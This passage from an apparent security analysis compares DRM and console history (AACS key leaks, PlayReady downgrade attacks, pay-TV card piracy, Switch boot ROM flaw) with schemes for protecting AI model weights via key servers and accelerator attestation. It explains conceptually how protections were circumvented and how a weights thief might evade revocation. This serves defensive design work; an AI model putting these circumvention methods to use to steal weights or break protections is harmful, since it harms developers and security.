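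The number of groups therefore depends on how many players the authority has to exclude. Before February 2007 nobody had extracted any device keys, so the authority knew of no compromised player to exclude. It could use the same grouping on every disc, and players with different device keys then computed the same processing key. The key that arnezami found in one program was this shared key, and it worked on disc after disc because the authority kept using it even when the media key changed.

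Princeton CITP called this a "strange quirk" in the selection of processing keys, and expected that on future discs such a key would open only one disc or a few. The key published in May opened more discs than that. Giving devices separate keys offered no protection once someone stole a key that the devices all computed. A weights system has the same problem later in its key chain, where every accelerator receives the same data key.

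### Widevine's three levels

A streaming service, which checks each device before sending a key, can also send a less valuable version of the film to a device that it trusts less. Google's Widevine, a DRM system on about five billion devices, sorts them into three levels for this purpose. Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis (2023), in *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems*, describe the levels as follows:

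- **L1:** The device handles both the keys and the decrypted video inside a TEE.
- **L2:** The device keeps the keys in the TEE but passes the decrypted video to ordinary software.
- **L3:** The device has no TEE, and ordinary software handles everything.

The security company Neodyme points out in *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3* that a service can reserve high-definition streams for Widevine's more secure levels. This limits what an attacker gains from a weak device. Researchers broke L3 in 2019, and in 2022 another group used an outdated device to recover the secret at the root of L3's protection. Rafi and colleagues report that the second group obtained only low-quality video because the services sent nothing better to L3 devices.

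The security of L1 varies between devices. Google writes the L3 software itself, but each chip manufacturer builds its own version of the L1 component, so a service that accepts L1 relies on dozens of products built by different companies to the same description. The researcher Zhao extracted the Widevine device secrets from the version on Qualcomm's chips. A talk at Recon (2025), a reverse-engineering conference, covered security failures in an old version of Android, a smart TV's TEE, Windows and a component of Intel's processors. Its announcement suggested that hardware DRM keys could, under the right conditions, be easier to obtain than one might expect.

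Services keep accepting weak devices because their customers own them. *Steal This Movie* (Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2013) noted that many mobile devices and cheaper computers lacked hardware protection, so DRM had to decrypt in software to work on them. Widevine on desktops was still fully software-based in August 2026, according to Roudot and Sabt (2026).

### PlayReady with its hardware protection switched off

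Microsoft's PlayReady has two corresponding levels. SL2000 covers devices that rely mainly on software, and SL3000 requires a TEE. According to Microsoft's *PlayReady Hardware DRM*, the company introduced SL3000 as the industry moved to full 1080p, 4K and other high resolutions, and to films released early.

Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* (2024) reports that a Windows user with an ordinary subscription could extract content keys from the software version of PlayReady, which is weaker than the hardware version. Adam Gowdiak, who runs this Polish research lab, extracted keys from Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max, Canal+ Online and Sky Showtime. He used the Canal+ Online keys to decrypt films in 1080p, whereas Widevine's attackers had obtained only low-quality video.

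Some of the PCs had hardware protection, but Gowdiak could switch it off. None of the five services insisted on it, and every license he received was for SL2000. This is called a downgrade attack, because the attacker gets the other side to use a weaker form of protection that it still supports. Gowdiak never had to break the hardware protection, however strong it was. The services could have stopped him by refusing SL2000, but they would also have shut out a large share of their Windows customers. In March 2024, 69 percent of Windows users were still on Windows 10, which used software protection by default on machines without suitable hardware.

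There is good evidence that the keys Gowdiak found were real. Each PlayReady license ends with a signature, and the key for checking it arrives in the same encrypted package as the content key. Gowdiak recovered the signature keys too and showed that they produced the correct signatures for all five services. He also published sample content keys so that the services could check them. Amazon told SecurityWeek (*Microsoft DRM Hack Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services*) that it had no evidence of anyone misusing the technique on Prime Video, but did not say whether its key was genuine. Microsoft said it knew of an issue affecting "a subset of content" protected by software and was working with partners to address it.

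Gowdiak had asked Microsoft to pay for the details under a commercial agreement, so he had a reason to stress their importance. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hacking Raises Questions on Vulnerability Disclosures* reports that he handed them over without payment in November 2024. Microsoft then declined to comment. In October 2025 he checked a fully updated Windows 10 PC and found that a fixed value his first attack depended on had not changed.

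### When a server accepts the wrong identity

Gowdiak also extracted the private keys that a PlayReady player uses to identify itself. With these keys, he could request licenses and decrypt the replies without running Microsoft's protected software. They were more useful than the content keys for individual films because they could be used to obtain new content keys for as long as servers accepted the stolen identity.

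Gowdiak tried this on a separate Canal+ service for set-top boxes. Two years earlier he had shown that he could download its films with the identity of a compromised box, and in August 2024 somebody revoked that box's certificate. In less than an hour, he replaced the box's identity with one from an ordinary Windows PC, and the service sent him licenses again. The certificates for Windows PCs and Canal+ boxes led back to the same Microsoft root key. The server checked for that root but didn't check whether the device was a set-top box.

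An AI key server could make the same mistake if it accepted any chip whose certificate led back to an approved manufacturer. An old or cheap product from that manufacturer would then be as useful to an attacker as its best one. The server has to check the exact model, firmware version and security mode, and reject any device that the weights' owner didn't intend to use, even if its certificate is valid.

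Even strict checks can fail if the stronger devices' secrets leak. In 2025, somebody published certificates for PlayReady's SL3000 level on GitHub. Red Hot Cyber reported that pirates could use them to decrypt 4K video, and that nobody knew where they had come from. Microsoft asked GitHub to remove them, which Red Hot Cyber took as confirmation that they were genuine. Amazon suspended an account over the leaked certificates, according to an email seen by TorrentFreak. A service that refused every SL2000 device would still have accepted these certificates until it learned of the leak and blocked them.

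### A claimed bypass at the highest settings

Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026), in *Now Playing in Plaintext*, claim to have bypassed both Widevine L1 and PlayReady SL3000 for audio. Decrypted sound has to leave the protected area to reach the audio hardware, and they copied it on the way, using software that ran beneath Windows. They did this without extracting any keys or breaking into the TEE. They call the attack a class break because it does not rely on a fault in any particular product.

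Their slides, from a talk in the Netherlands in June, list eight successful tests and announce a demonstration on Netflix with SL3000. Only two tests, one with each DRM system, were at the highest security levels, and both produced stereo sound from Netflix. The others involved Widevine L3, Spotify's own system or DRM that they could not identify. The slides include no claim that anyone copied the picture, which stays encrypted on its way to the screen. Ruytenberg and colleagues reported the problem in September 2025 and still listed the vendors' response as pending nine months later.

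The slides also say that L1 had no known vulnerabilities before this, which overlooks Zhao's extraction of L1 secrets from Qualcomm's chips. If the newer claim holds up, though, it is broader, because replacing one manufacturer's chip would not fix the flaw. Extending the protection to audio hardware would make all existing audio devices obsolete, according to Ruytenberg and colleagues. Sending sound only through HDCP-protected connections would exclude most speakers and headphones. Either way, the service would have to refuse equipment its customers already own.

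Model weights have to enter an accelerator, and one without its own TEE may not protect them. This leaves a gap similar to the one created when sound has to reach a speaker, except that the weights are exposed on entering the chip and don't have to leave it.

### One model on several kinds of chip

AI developers increasingly run the same model on different accelerators. Jang reports that Anthropic trains and deploys its models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. In October 2025 OpenAI announced agreements with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its NVIDIA chips, starting in 2026.

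When Jang surveyed the public documentation around the beginning of 2026, only NVIDIA's accelerators had confidential computing on the chip itself. Manufacturers can add the feature in any new generation, so the table describes the chips available at that time.

| Accelerator | Protection on the chip | Protection around it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell | TEE with its own attestation | The host processor can have a TEE too |
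| AMD Instinct | No TEE | A TEE on the host processor, with an encrypted and authenticated link to the accelerator |
| Google TPUv7 | Secure startup, but no memory encryption | Confidential virtual machines on the host processor |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's | Amazon's Nitro system isolates the machine and attests its software |

NVIDIA's confidential computing feature also has gaps. The H100 restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt the contents, and the timing of data transfers could reveal information. On AMD's chips, an attacker who breaks the host processor's TEE can reach the accelerator through it, and researchers have attacked that type of TEE. In May 2024, Google DeepMind included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework, but the TPUs still lacked the feature in October 2025.

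If a developer puts the same weights on all these chips, someone who extracts them from a TPU or a Trainium chip doesn't need to attack NVIDIA's TEE. Encrypting the model with a different key for each type of chip wouldn't help, because the attacker would get the same model from any of them. For the same reason, separate keys for hardware and software players didn't protect films on Blu-ray.

However, a chip's location matters as much as the chip itself. An unprotected TPU inside one of Google's data centers may well be safer than an H100 on a customer's premises. Jang's rule that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip should therefore apply to each combination of chip and location. But to an attacker who already has administrator access inside the data center, the TPU's lack of protection is as useful as a PC's readable memory was to arnezami.

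### Refusing the weaker chips

A key server can refuse to release the weights key to any chip without adequate protection. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on PlayReady describes a precedent in DRM, where content owners can refuse to deliver to players that haven't been upgraded recently. The streaming services Gowdiak tested could have required hardware protection but didn't. An AI developer has less reason to be lenient, because the users of its model don't own the accelerators and rarely care which kind runs the model, so the developer can refuse a chip without losing customers.

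A developer that withholds keys from weaker accelerators still loses their capacity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has 100,000 accelerators of equal speed, 40,000 of them adequately protected, and needs 70,000 to serve its best model at busy times. If the key server refuses the other 60,000, the developer is 30,000 short. It can buy more protected accelerators, if the manufacturer has any to sell, or make its users wait. Either choice costs money every day, while the benefit is preventing a theft that might not have happened anyway. The people running the service will be under pressure to grant an exception, and a single exception is enough to put the weights on a chip without adequate protection. Jang expects this restriction to become harder to maintain as developers use more kinds of hardware.

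A developer can reduce the cost by reserving its most valuable model for protected chips and running smaller models on the rest. Streaming services similarly send low-resolution video to L3 devices. This works as long as the smaller models are worth much less to a thief. A compressed copy of the best model would be a poor choice because it might keep most of the original's abilities, just as a 1080p copy of a film is good enough for most people who would have watched it in 4K.

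Relying on a single type of chip also makes it harder to refuse that type later. Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argued that hardware DRM was brittle, citing the loss of HDCP's master key, and that software schemes could recover from a break more flexibly. If a developer accepts only one family of accelerators and someone finds a class break in it, the developer has to stop serving the model or keep sending the key to chips it knows are broken. With two well-protected families, it could refuse one and keep using the other, though it would have had to defend both until then. Adding a second family makes sense if it is about as secure as the first, but adding a much weaker one for capacity brings back the problem of the software players.

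Refusing a chip at deployment doesn't protect the weights during training, when they are in the accelerators' memory and change constantly. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not support confidential computing for large-scale training, and Blackwell is only beginning to address this. If a developer trains on TPUs or Trainium and then serves the model only from locked NVIDIA chips, the complete weights have still been in the memory of accelerators that its own key server would reject.

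## Whether a leaked key can be revoked: AACS discs and pay-TV cards

The designers of AACS expected some players to leak their keys and planned to revoke those keys. After arnezami published the first processing key, Schneier wrote in *More AACS Cracking* (2007) that it remained to be seen how well the recovery mechanisms of the two disc formats would work. Revocation can stop the leaking player from opening new discs and protect later films from everyone who learned the leaked key. It can never give the studios back control of films already on sale, because the leaked key still opens those discs.

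### Excluding one player out of eight

AACS has room for about two billion players. A separate 16-byte wrapped key for each would take up 34 gigabytes of a disc that holds at most 50. AACS therefore uses subset difference, a method that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001, which lets a single wrapped key serve every player except one.

In a small example, eight players, numbered 1 to 8, sit at the bottom of a branching tree. The top of the tree splits into two halves, 1–4 and 5–8. Each half splits into two pairs, and each pair into two players. The authority picks a random secret number for the top and uses a one-way function to compute the number at every other point from the number directly above it. Anyone who knows the number at one point can compute all the numbers below it, but not those above it.

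The authority then gives each player just enough numbers to compute every other player's number but not its own. Player 3 gets the numbers for 5–8, 1–2 and player 4. It can use the 5–8 number to compute the numbers of players 5 to 8, and the 1–2 number to compute those of players 1 and 2. It can't compute its own because it would need the number for 3–4, 1–4 or the top, and it has none of these.

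Suppose player 3's keys leak. The authority encrypts the next film's media key under player 3's number and puts that one entry on the disc:

- Player 4 already has player 3's number.
- Players 1 and 2 have the number for 3–4 and compute player 3's number from it in one step.
- Players 5 to 8 have the number for 1–4 and compute it in two steps.

All seven can play the film. Player 3 can't, and neither can anyone who has copied its keys.

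If player 6's keys leak as well, these numbers are no longer enough, because player 6 can compute player 3's number and player 3 can compute player 6's. The authority now needs one entry for players 1–4 except 3 and another for players 5–8 except 6, so each half and each pair has its own set of numbers that only its members can use. Each player holds six numbers: three for the whole tree, two for its half and one for its pair. The list on the disc gets longer as the authority revokes more players, but not as manufacturers sell more of them.

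### The tree in AACS

The AACS tree has 31 levels (Finney 2007, *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'*). The system applies subset difference only to the lowest 22 levels, which divides the tree into 512 separate trees with about 4.2 million places each. By the same count as in the example, a player holds 1 + 2 + … + 22 = 253 device keys.

Subset difference must always exclude at least one player, even before any keys have leaked, so AACS reserved one place in each tree for a player that didn't exist. In the small example, player 8 would never be sold, and every disc would be encrypted under player 8's number, which players 1 to 7 can all compute. The processing key that arnezami found corresponded to one of these nonexistent players.

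Finney believed that each hardware player had its own place in the tree, while all copies of a software player shared one. The authority could therefore revoke a single hardware player without affecting other owners, but revoking a program cut off everyone who used it. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out that blacklisting the programs would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs. Manufacturers issued new versions with new keys, which customers needed to play discs mastered after 23 April.

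To revoke a player, the authority also has to know which one leaked, and it can learn little about that from a processing key. Princeton CITP's *AACS* found that all existing discs listed the same 512 processing keys, of which any player could compute exactly one. Arnezami's key therefore narrowed the source to about 0.2 percent of all possible players. But Finney thought that only one of the 512 groups, or trees, of players was in use, in which case every player on the market could compute the key and publishing it did not narrow the source at all. This did not matter for Arnezami's key because the hackers had openly discussed which programs they were attacking. Finney warned that if somebody published a processing key taken from a hardware player, the authority would seemingly have no way to tell which player to revoke.

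### How long each version lasted

The authority gave each new media key block a version number. The gaps between the first discs to use a version and the first report that somebody had circumvented it vary widely:

| Version | First discs | Circumvention reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
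| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Same day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 days |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

These dates rest largely on forum posts, and the record is incomplete after 2009. The authority never used versions 2, 5 and 6, and for versions 4 and 10 only the date of circumvention survives. Version 1's 301 days overstate its strength, because hobbyists didn't start extracting keys until December 2006. For version 3, someone claimed to have got the keys from a preview disc of the *Matrix* trilogy.

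The long gaps for versions 9 and 12 may reflect a change in the source of the dates rather than better protection. The dates for versions 7 and 8 come from the forum of SlySoft, a company that sold a copying program, while those for versions 9 and 12 come from hobbyists on Doom9. A company can update its program without publishing the key, so hobbyists may have taken six months to find a key that SlySoft's program already used. Freedom to Tinker, the blog where the Princeton researchers published their analysis, reported that circumvention had become commercial. By then Hollywood had released four generations of discs, changing the keys every ninety days, and the popular tools could still decrypt them all.

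A 90-day cycle does little against attackers who need five days to catch up. A film released on the first day of the cycle is protected for five days, and one released on day 30 is not protected at all. If releases are evenly spread, about 94 percent of films come out after the attackers have caught up. If the attackers had needed 180 days each time, every film would have been protected for at least 90 days. That might have satisfied the studios if, as one reader of the blog believed, most of a film's revenue comes in the first days and weeks.

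The authority was also slow to respond. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) argued that the value of blacklisting depends on how quickly the authority blacklists each leaked key. Arnezami published his key on 11 February, and the first discs it couldn't open went on sale 100 days later. Finney thought new discs might take weeks or even months to prepare, so a leaked key would stay useful for that long however quickly the authority identified its source.

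### Publishing title keys but hiding the device keys

An attacker can delay revocation further by keeping his device keys secret and giving out only title keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS* describes a website that could do this on request, a service cryptographers call a decryption oracle. A user uploads the header from a disc, and the site uses the attacker's device keys to work out the title key and sends it back.

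The authority can trace the hidden device keys by uploading fake headers to the site. It makes a header that only half of all players can decrypt. If the site returns a title key, the device keys came from that half; if not, they came from the other half. The authority then divides the remaining players in two and repeats the test. It takes three tests to identify one player out of eight, and 31 to identify one out of two billion.

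The operator can make tracing harder by using keys from several players, pretending that he can't decrypt some headers, or limiting who may send them. Readers suggested that he answer only headers that match discs on sale. One reader also objected that the proof behind the tracing method assumes a captured decoder with no memory of earlier tests, but a website can remember them. *Pirate Evolution*, by Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, lists the same assumption, and also the assumption that the decoder can't lock itself when it detects a test. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that tracing will work against a careful operator.

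AACS also had a way to trace published title keys. A disc can carry several versions of a few short passages, with each version encrypted under a different key. Each player can decrypt only one version of each passage, so the keys an attacker publishes help identify the player he took them from. In February 2007 Princeton CITP had seen no disc that used this feature and could not explain why. One reader replied that nobody needed tracing while all the hackers were using the same two programs. Freedom to Tinker doubted that the feature would make AACS much more effective against smart attackers, because its analysis already assumed that the authority could identify a player once an attacker had taken many keys from it.

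Even after identifying the player, the authority may prefer not to revoke it. Princeton CITP used a simple game-theory model to explain why. As long as the attacker's device keys work on new discs, he has a reason to keep them secret. Once the authority revokes them, he loses nothing by publishing them, which would open every older disc at once. The authority therefore has to weigh the older films that revocation would expose against the new ones it would protect.

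Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 older films are still secure and that attackers would need ten months to crack another player. If the attacker publishes title keys for five new films a month, revoking his device keys saves 50 films and loses 100, so the authority does better not to revoke them. He can publish keys for up to nine films a month before revocation becomes worthwhile. If a new film is worth five times as much as an old one, the limit drops to just under two a month. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a later post in the series, assumes that the authority wants to maximize the revenue that AACS brings the studios, so the value of the films matters more than their number.

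The attacker's threat works only while the old discs are secure. When the authority revoked WinDVD's keys in April 2007, arnezami's processing key had already opened all the old discs, so the authority had none left to protect.

### Several decoders from one stolen player

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu found that an attacker can keep using stolen device keys for a long time even when tracing and revocation both work as designed. They consider an attacker who sells pirate decoders and releases a new model whenever the authority disables the last one.

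In the eight-player example, with place 8 unassigned, an attacker who has player 3's keys can build his first decoder with only the key that players 1–7 share, which opens every current disc. The authority buys a decoder and examines it, but any of the seven players could have supplied that key. It can still disable the decoder by splitting the group, so that new discs carry one entry for players 1–4 and another for players 5–7. The attacker then releases a second decoder with the key for players 1–4. When the authority splits that group, he releases a third with the key for players 3 and 4, and finally a fourth with a key that only player 3 can compute. The authority therefore has to disable three decoders before it sees one that identifies the player.

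The attacker gets roughly one generation of decoder per level of the tree from each stolen player, so a single tree with 31 levels would allow up to 31 generations per player, or more than 300 from ten players. These figures are somewhat too high because AACS started with the tree already split into parts. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu give 23 generations per player for a tree that starts in 256 parts. For the 512 parts that Finney describes, the same formula gives 22, or 220 from ten players. If the authority needed one 90-day cycle to disable each generation, 220 generations would last 54 years.

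Ten players yield ten times as many generations as one because the authority tries to keep the list on the disc short. Once it has revoked player 3, it merges the small groups back into larger ones, and the attacker can start again from a large group with the next player's keys. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu proved that a system is immune if it encrypts the key separately for each player, because a decoder can then always be traced to its source. For AACS, that would have required the 34-gigabyte list. There is no sign that anyone attacked AACS this way, and its actual attackers found new keys fast enough by other means.

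### The takedown letters of 2007

Revocation could not protect discs already sold, so the authority tried to stop people from learning the key that opened them. On 17 April 2007, two months after arnezami published the key, the authority's lawyers began sending takedown demands to websites. According to Cohn, a lawyer at the EFF, the lawyers treated the key as a technology for circumventing copy protection, or a component of one, which American law restricts whether or not anyone holds a copyright in it. They did not claim copyright in the key, which was only 16 bytes long. Cohn found it hard to predict how a court would rule, but thought that companies hosting the key might be liable for damages even if they removed it when asked.

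On 1 May the news site Digg received a demand and began deleting stories that contained the key. Digg's users, who chose its front page by voting, filled it with the key until the company gave in. By the next morning a web search for the key found nearly 300,000 pages, and by the end of the week almost 700,000. People printed the key on T-shirts and set it to music.

Finney thought the lawyers' tactics were excessive for a key that would soon be useless on new discs, and suspected they were meant to discourage people from spreading future keys. If so, the tactics failed within weeks, when the next processing key appeared in a comment on Freedom to Tinker.

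### Pay-TV: new cards and live broadcasts

Satellite broadcasters had faced similar attacks in the 1990s and eventually contained them. Metzger (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, argued that the designers of AACS had adopted methods that suited pay-TV without considering how discs differed. A broadcaster that changes its keys can disrupt only the signal in transit, while a studio has stocks of discs made with the old keys. A broadcaster also has a continuing relationship with its subscribers and can send them new cards. A pirate viewer needs a constant supply of new keys because he can't go back for last month's programs.

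Metzger concluded that slow leaks do broadcasters little harm, but that attackers could effectively destroy AACS by releasing one key every couple of months, because the studios wanted to control a film for years. The studios hoped, for example, to sell it again to the same customers in a later format. Metzger did not think anyone could design a system to withstand slow leaks if the players were offline and entirely under attackers' control.

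Pay-TV broadcasters struggled to cut off viewers who hadn't paid. In the systems of the 1990s, the subscriber's smart card supplied a new key, called a control word, about every half second to unscramble the picture. Some viewers recorded scrambled programs and decrypted them later with control words that others had posted online. Broadcasters could send an order to disable the card of a customer who stopped paying, but hobbyists built blockers that kept these orders from reaching the card.

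The most damaging hobbyist attack described in *Copyright and DRM* began when someone bought a second-hand PC and recovered deleted files from its hard disk. The files contained one operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys, which were global secrets. Enthusiasts could use these keys to write software that imitated a subscriber's card and ignored commands to switch off. Even the best smart card could not have prevented this, because the keys came from the PC.

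Commercial pirates reverse-engineered pay-TV cards and sold copies within months of each new issue. Replacing the cards cost several dollars per subscriber, and subscriptions were usually below $20 a month, so operators didn't want to do it more than once a year. In mid-1995 the main British satellite broadcaster, Sky, was losing 5 percent of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin.

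Between card issues, the operators used broadcast messages against pirate cards. Some cards could run program code contained in these messages. Engineers bought pirate cards and looked for any calculation that gave a different result on a genuine card, even if the difference was accidental. They then made the control words depend on that calculation, so pirate cards produced the wrong control words while genuine cards kept working.

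One system, Eurocrypt, also had a revocation tree. Each card held the group keys on the path from its own key to the master key at the top. To exclude a card, the operator sent a new master key encrypted for the half of the tree without that card, then for the quarter without it in the other half, and so on down the tree. With ten million customers, this took fewer than 50 messages, or about five seconds at the usual ten messages a second. Addressing every card separately would have taken more than eleven days. Unlike an AACS player, which has only the keys its manufacturer installed, the cards could store new keys.

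Broadcasters could also choose when to disable a pirate's cards. It worked best to wait until he had many customers, because he would first drive out his competitors and then lose his customers' trust when the cards stopped working. One cable station advertised a free T-shirt but hid the telephone number from legitimate viewers, so everyone who called was using a pirate card.

Several developments eventually contained the piracy. Manufacturers built secret algorithms into the cards' circuits, so only a handful of laboratories could copy them, and the industry gave many of those laboratories consulting work. The industry also pursued the main pirates. Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card and sold the copies through a company in Ireland, where selling them was still legal. Sky's security consultants placed a spy in his Dublin office, and the spy copied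 documents showing that Cary ran the business from Britain. Sky prosecuted him privately, and its detectives tracked him to New Zealand after he absconded from an open prison. It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, but all of them benefited from the pirates' need to keep supplying customers with working cards, which made them easier to find than someone who posts a disc key anonymously and disappears.

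### Revoking access to a model

Suppose a thief copies a developer's encrypted weights file and later gets the data key from a compromised accelerator. The developer can revoke the accelerator and re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, but the old key still opens the thief's copy, just as arnezami's processing key still opens old discs. This is true regardless of whether the thief stole the file or the key first, or how much time passed in between.

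Revocation can still stop a thief who has the file and an accelerator's attestation key but not yet the data key. An AACS disc carries its own wrapped keys, so a stolen device key opens it forever. With the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the thief must request the data key from a server. If the developer revokes the accelerator before that request, the stolen file stays encrypted. The developer also avoids the AACS authority's dilemma, since the thief gains nothing by publishing an attestation key that the server refuses. Because the server encrypts the data key separately for each accelerator, the design uses the arrangement that Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu proved immune, without having to fit a list of two billion entries on a disc.

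Revocation depends on the developer learning of the leak in time. The AACS authority and the broadcasters learned of most leaks because the attackers published keys or sold cards. Someone who steals weights to run them privately does neither, and offers no public service for the developer to probe with fake requests. The server's log would show a key request from an approved accelerator, the same entry that every model load produces.

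If the thief publishes what he took, the developer could trace it to a data center, provided it had prepared. It could encrypt the file under a different key for each data center, so that a leaked data key would show which one it came from. When a reader asked Princeton CITP why the studios didn't change the title key every 10,000 discs, another replied that each change would require an expensive new master. By contrast, encrypting a two-terabyte file again for each data center costs very little. A leaked copy of the decrypted weights would still be identical from every data center, unless the developer had made small changes to each one's copy, as AACS could do with short passages of a film.

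The pay-TV blockers show a risk for models installed on a customer's premises. If the accelerators keep the data key until they receive an order to delete it, the customer can prevent the deletion by disconnecting them from the network. It would be safer to make the key expire unless the server renews it, so that a disconnected accelerator stops working. This helps only if the accelerator enforces the expiry. An attacker who has broken into it can copy the key before it expires and keep using the copy.

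The developer's next model is more like a future broadcast. The developer can fix the loader, refuse the compromised accelerators and release the new weights under a new key, so the thief will have to break the protection again to get them. But the thief still has a working model, whereas a pirate viewer whose card was disabled had nothing to watch. Revocation protects most of what the developer has to sell if the new model is much better than the stolen one, but little if it is a minor revision.

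## Attackers who own the device: game consoles

The AACS keys that hobbyists published in 2007 came from programs on ordinary PCs. The natural remedy is to move the secrets into a chip that its owner can't read, as console manufacturers have tried to do for decades. Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo build their consoles around processors that hold secret keys and run only approved software. But the people they most want to keep out are their own customers, who have the console in hand. Like the holder of a smart card in Schneier and Shostack's paper, a buyer can run any experiment, from restarting the console thousands of times under abnormal conditions to grinding the chip away layer by layer.

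An attacker who breaks into one console may learn something that applies only to that console or to all of them. If every console has its own key and extracting one takes a month in a laboratory, the next console will take another month. A class break works on all of them, although it may still take some effort to use on each one. Exploiting the Switch's flaw took little more than a cable, while exploiting the Xbox One's requires work on the circuit board. Console makers care about this effort because copied games run only on modified consoles, and most owners won't go to much trouble. The same effort does little to protect model weights, because an attacker needs to modify only one accelerator to release them.

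The table compares five consoles. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage or clock so that it skips or miscalculates a security check.

| Console | What attackers reached | Kind of flaw | Could the maker fix consoles already sold? | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox (2001) | The key to the startup software, identical in every console | The secret crossed an unencrypted connection | No | Under 3 months |
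| Xbox 360 (2005) | Control of the startup software | Fault injection | Not fully | About 6 years |
| Xbox One (2013) | Control of the boot ROM stage and everything after it | Fault injection | No | About 12 years |
| Switch (2017) | Control of the boot ROM stage, and keys stored in the chip | A programming error in the boot ROM | No | 13 months |
| PlayStation 5 (2020) | Keys to the startup software | Not known | No | 1 year (claim), 5 years (leak) |

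### One secret in every Xbox

The original Xbox kept its operating system in an ordinary memory chip that anyone could rewrite. To stop owners from substituting their own software, Microsoft hid a 512-byte program in a different chip, made specially for the console. At power-on, the main processor fetched and ran this program, which decrypted the next piece of software with a 128-bit key. Every Xbox contained the same program and key. Microsoft also put a decoy in the rewritable chip, a similar program with the wrong algorithm and keys.

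*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes how Huang, then a student at MIT, read the real program. He ruled out opening the chip, which would have taken an electron microscope, and tapping the main memory, which had 128 data lines. Instead, he tapped a connection between two of the console's chips, which had only ten signals and carried the secret program unencrypted to the processor. Microsoft had assumed that this connection was too fast to tap. A commercial instrument that could do it cost more than $25,000, but Huang built his own in three weeks of spare time, for about $50 a board. According to the security company RET2 (2023), he had the program within three months of the console's launch.

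Anyone with the key could now encrypt their own startup software, and the console would accept it, because it checked only that a particular 32-bit number appeared near the end after decryption. Owners didn't even need the key. A hacker called visor pointed out to Huang that the console read some early setup commands unencrypted from the rewritable chip, and that changing them could make it skip the decryption altogether. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) lists these and other errors, and notes that Microsoft had wanted a finished console in less than two years.

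Huang recommended that the console check a digital signature instead, as the PlayStation 3 later did. He acknowledged that the console's owner could still read Microsoft's software as it crossed the connection. A console maker can tolerate this because it mainly wants to control what the machine runs. The same weakness would be unacceptable for model weights, since reading them is enough to steal them.

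Encrypting the connection would have kept the program secret, but Huang estimated that this would increase the connection's power use more than tenfold, because an encrypted link transmits random-looking data even when idle. Processors have since improved, and *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists fast built-in encryption among the features of the Xbox One X's chip. Designs for hardware-locked weights also encrypt the data on its way to the accelerator, so they avoid the fault that Huang exploited.

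### A boot ROM error in the Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with a Tegra X1, an NVIDIA processor also used in other companies' products. Thirteen months later, Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) reported a flaw that affected every Switch then on sale.

Kate Temkin of the hacker group ReSwitched had found the flaw in the chip's boot ROM. Temkin (2018) explains in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the boot ROM includes a recovery mode, which lets a manufacturer load software over USB when the chip can't start normally. Recovery commands need a valid signature, but the code that answers routine USB queries mistakenly let the connected computer decide how much data the chip copied. A reply that should have been two bytes long could run to 65,535, enough to overwrite the memory that determined what the chip would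 do next. An attacker could therefore take control before the chip had checked any signature.

The attacker's code could also read the keys stored in the chip's fuses, because the chip had not yet blocked access to them. Fuses are tiny components that a manufacturer permanently alters to record data. Temkin believed the flaw existed in all Tegra chips released before the T186, whatever software they ran.

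NVIDIA had provided a way to correct boot ROM errors with small patches, but these are also stored in fuses, which manufacturers lock before selling a device. Nintendo could therefore fix only new consoles, as fail0verflow, which had its own version of the attack, said in a statement quoted by Digital Trends. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) said Nintendo might still detect hacked consoles and bar them from online play. It added that the games were separately encrypted, so controlling the console didn't automatically let people copy them.

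A key server could try to bar hacked accelerators in the same way, but they would be harder to recognize. An attacker who controls the chip from the boot ROM onward can falsify its measurements, and may also be able to copy its attestation key if the key is stored in fuses. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Switch as an example of an unpatchable flaw and warns that owners may have to replace such devices. Unlike Nintendo's customers, an AI developer would have good reason to do so, but replacing tens of thousands of accelerators would be very expensive.

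Temkin published the flaw partly because other groups seemed to have it or an equivalent, and one had said it would sell access to its version. The launch-to-break times in the table are upper limits, because someone may have broken a console earlier without telling anyone.

### The PlayStation 5's keys

There is less evidence about the PlayStation 5. In November 2021, a year after the console's launch, fail0verflow claimed to have root keys that could decrypt its system software. That claim prompted Schneier's remarks about hack-proof computers. On 31 December 2025, according to Notebookcheck, somebody published what seemed to be the console's boot ROM keys. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* called the leak alleged and noted that Sony had made no statement. It isn't clear how anyone obtained the keys, or whether they were the ones fail0verflow had claimed to have.

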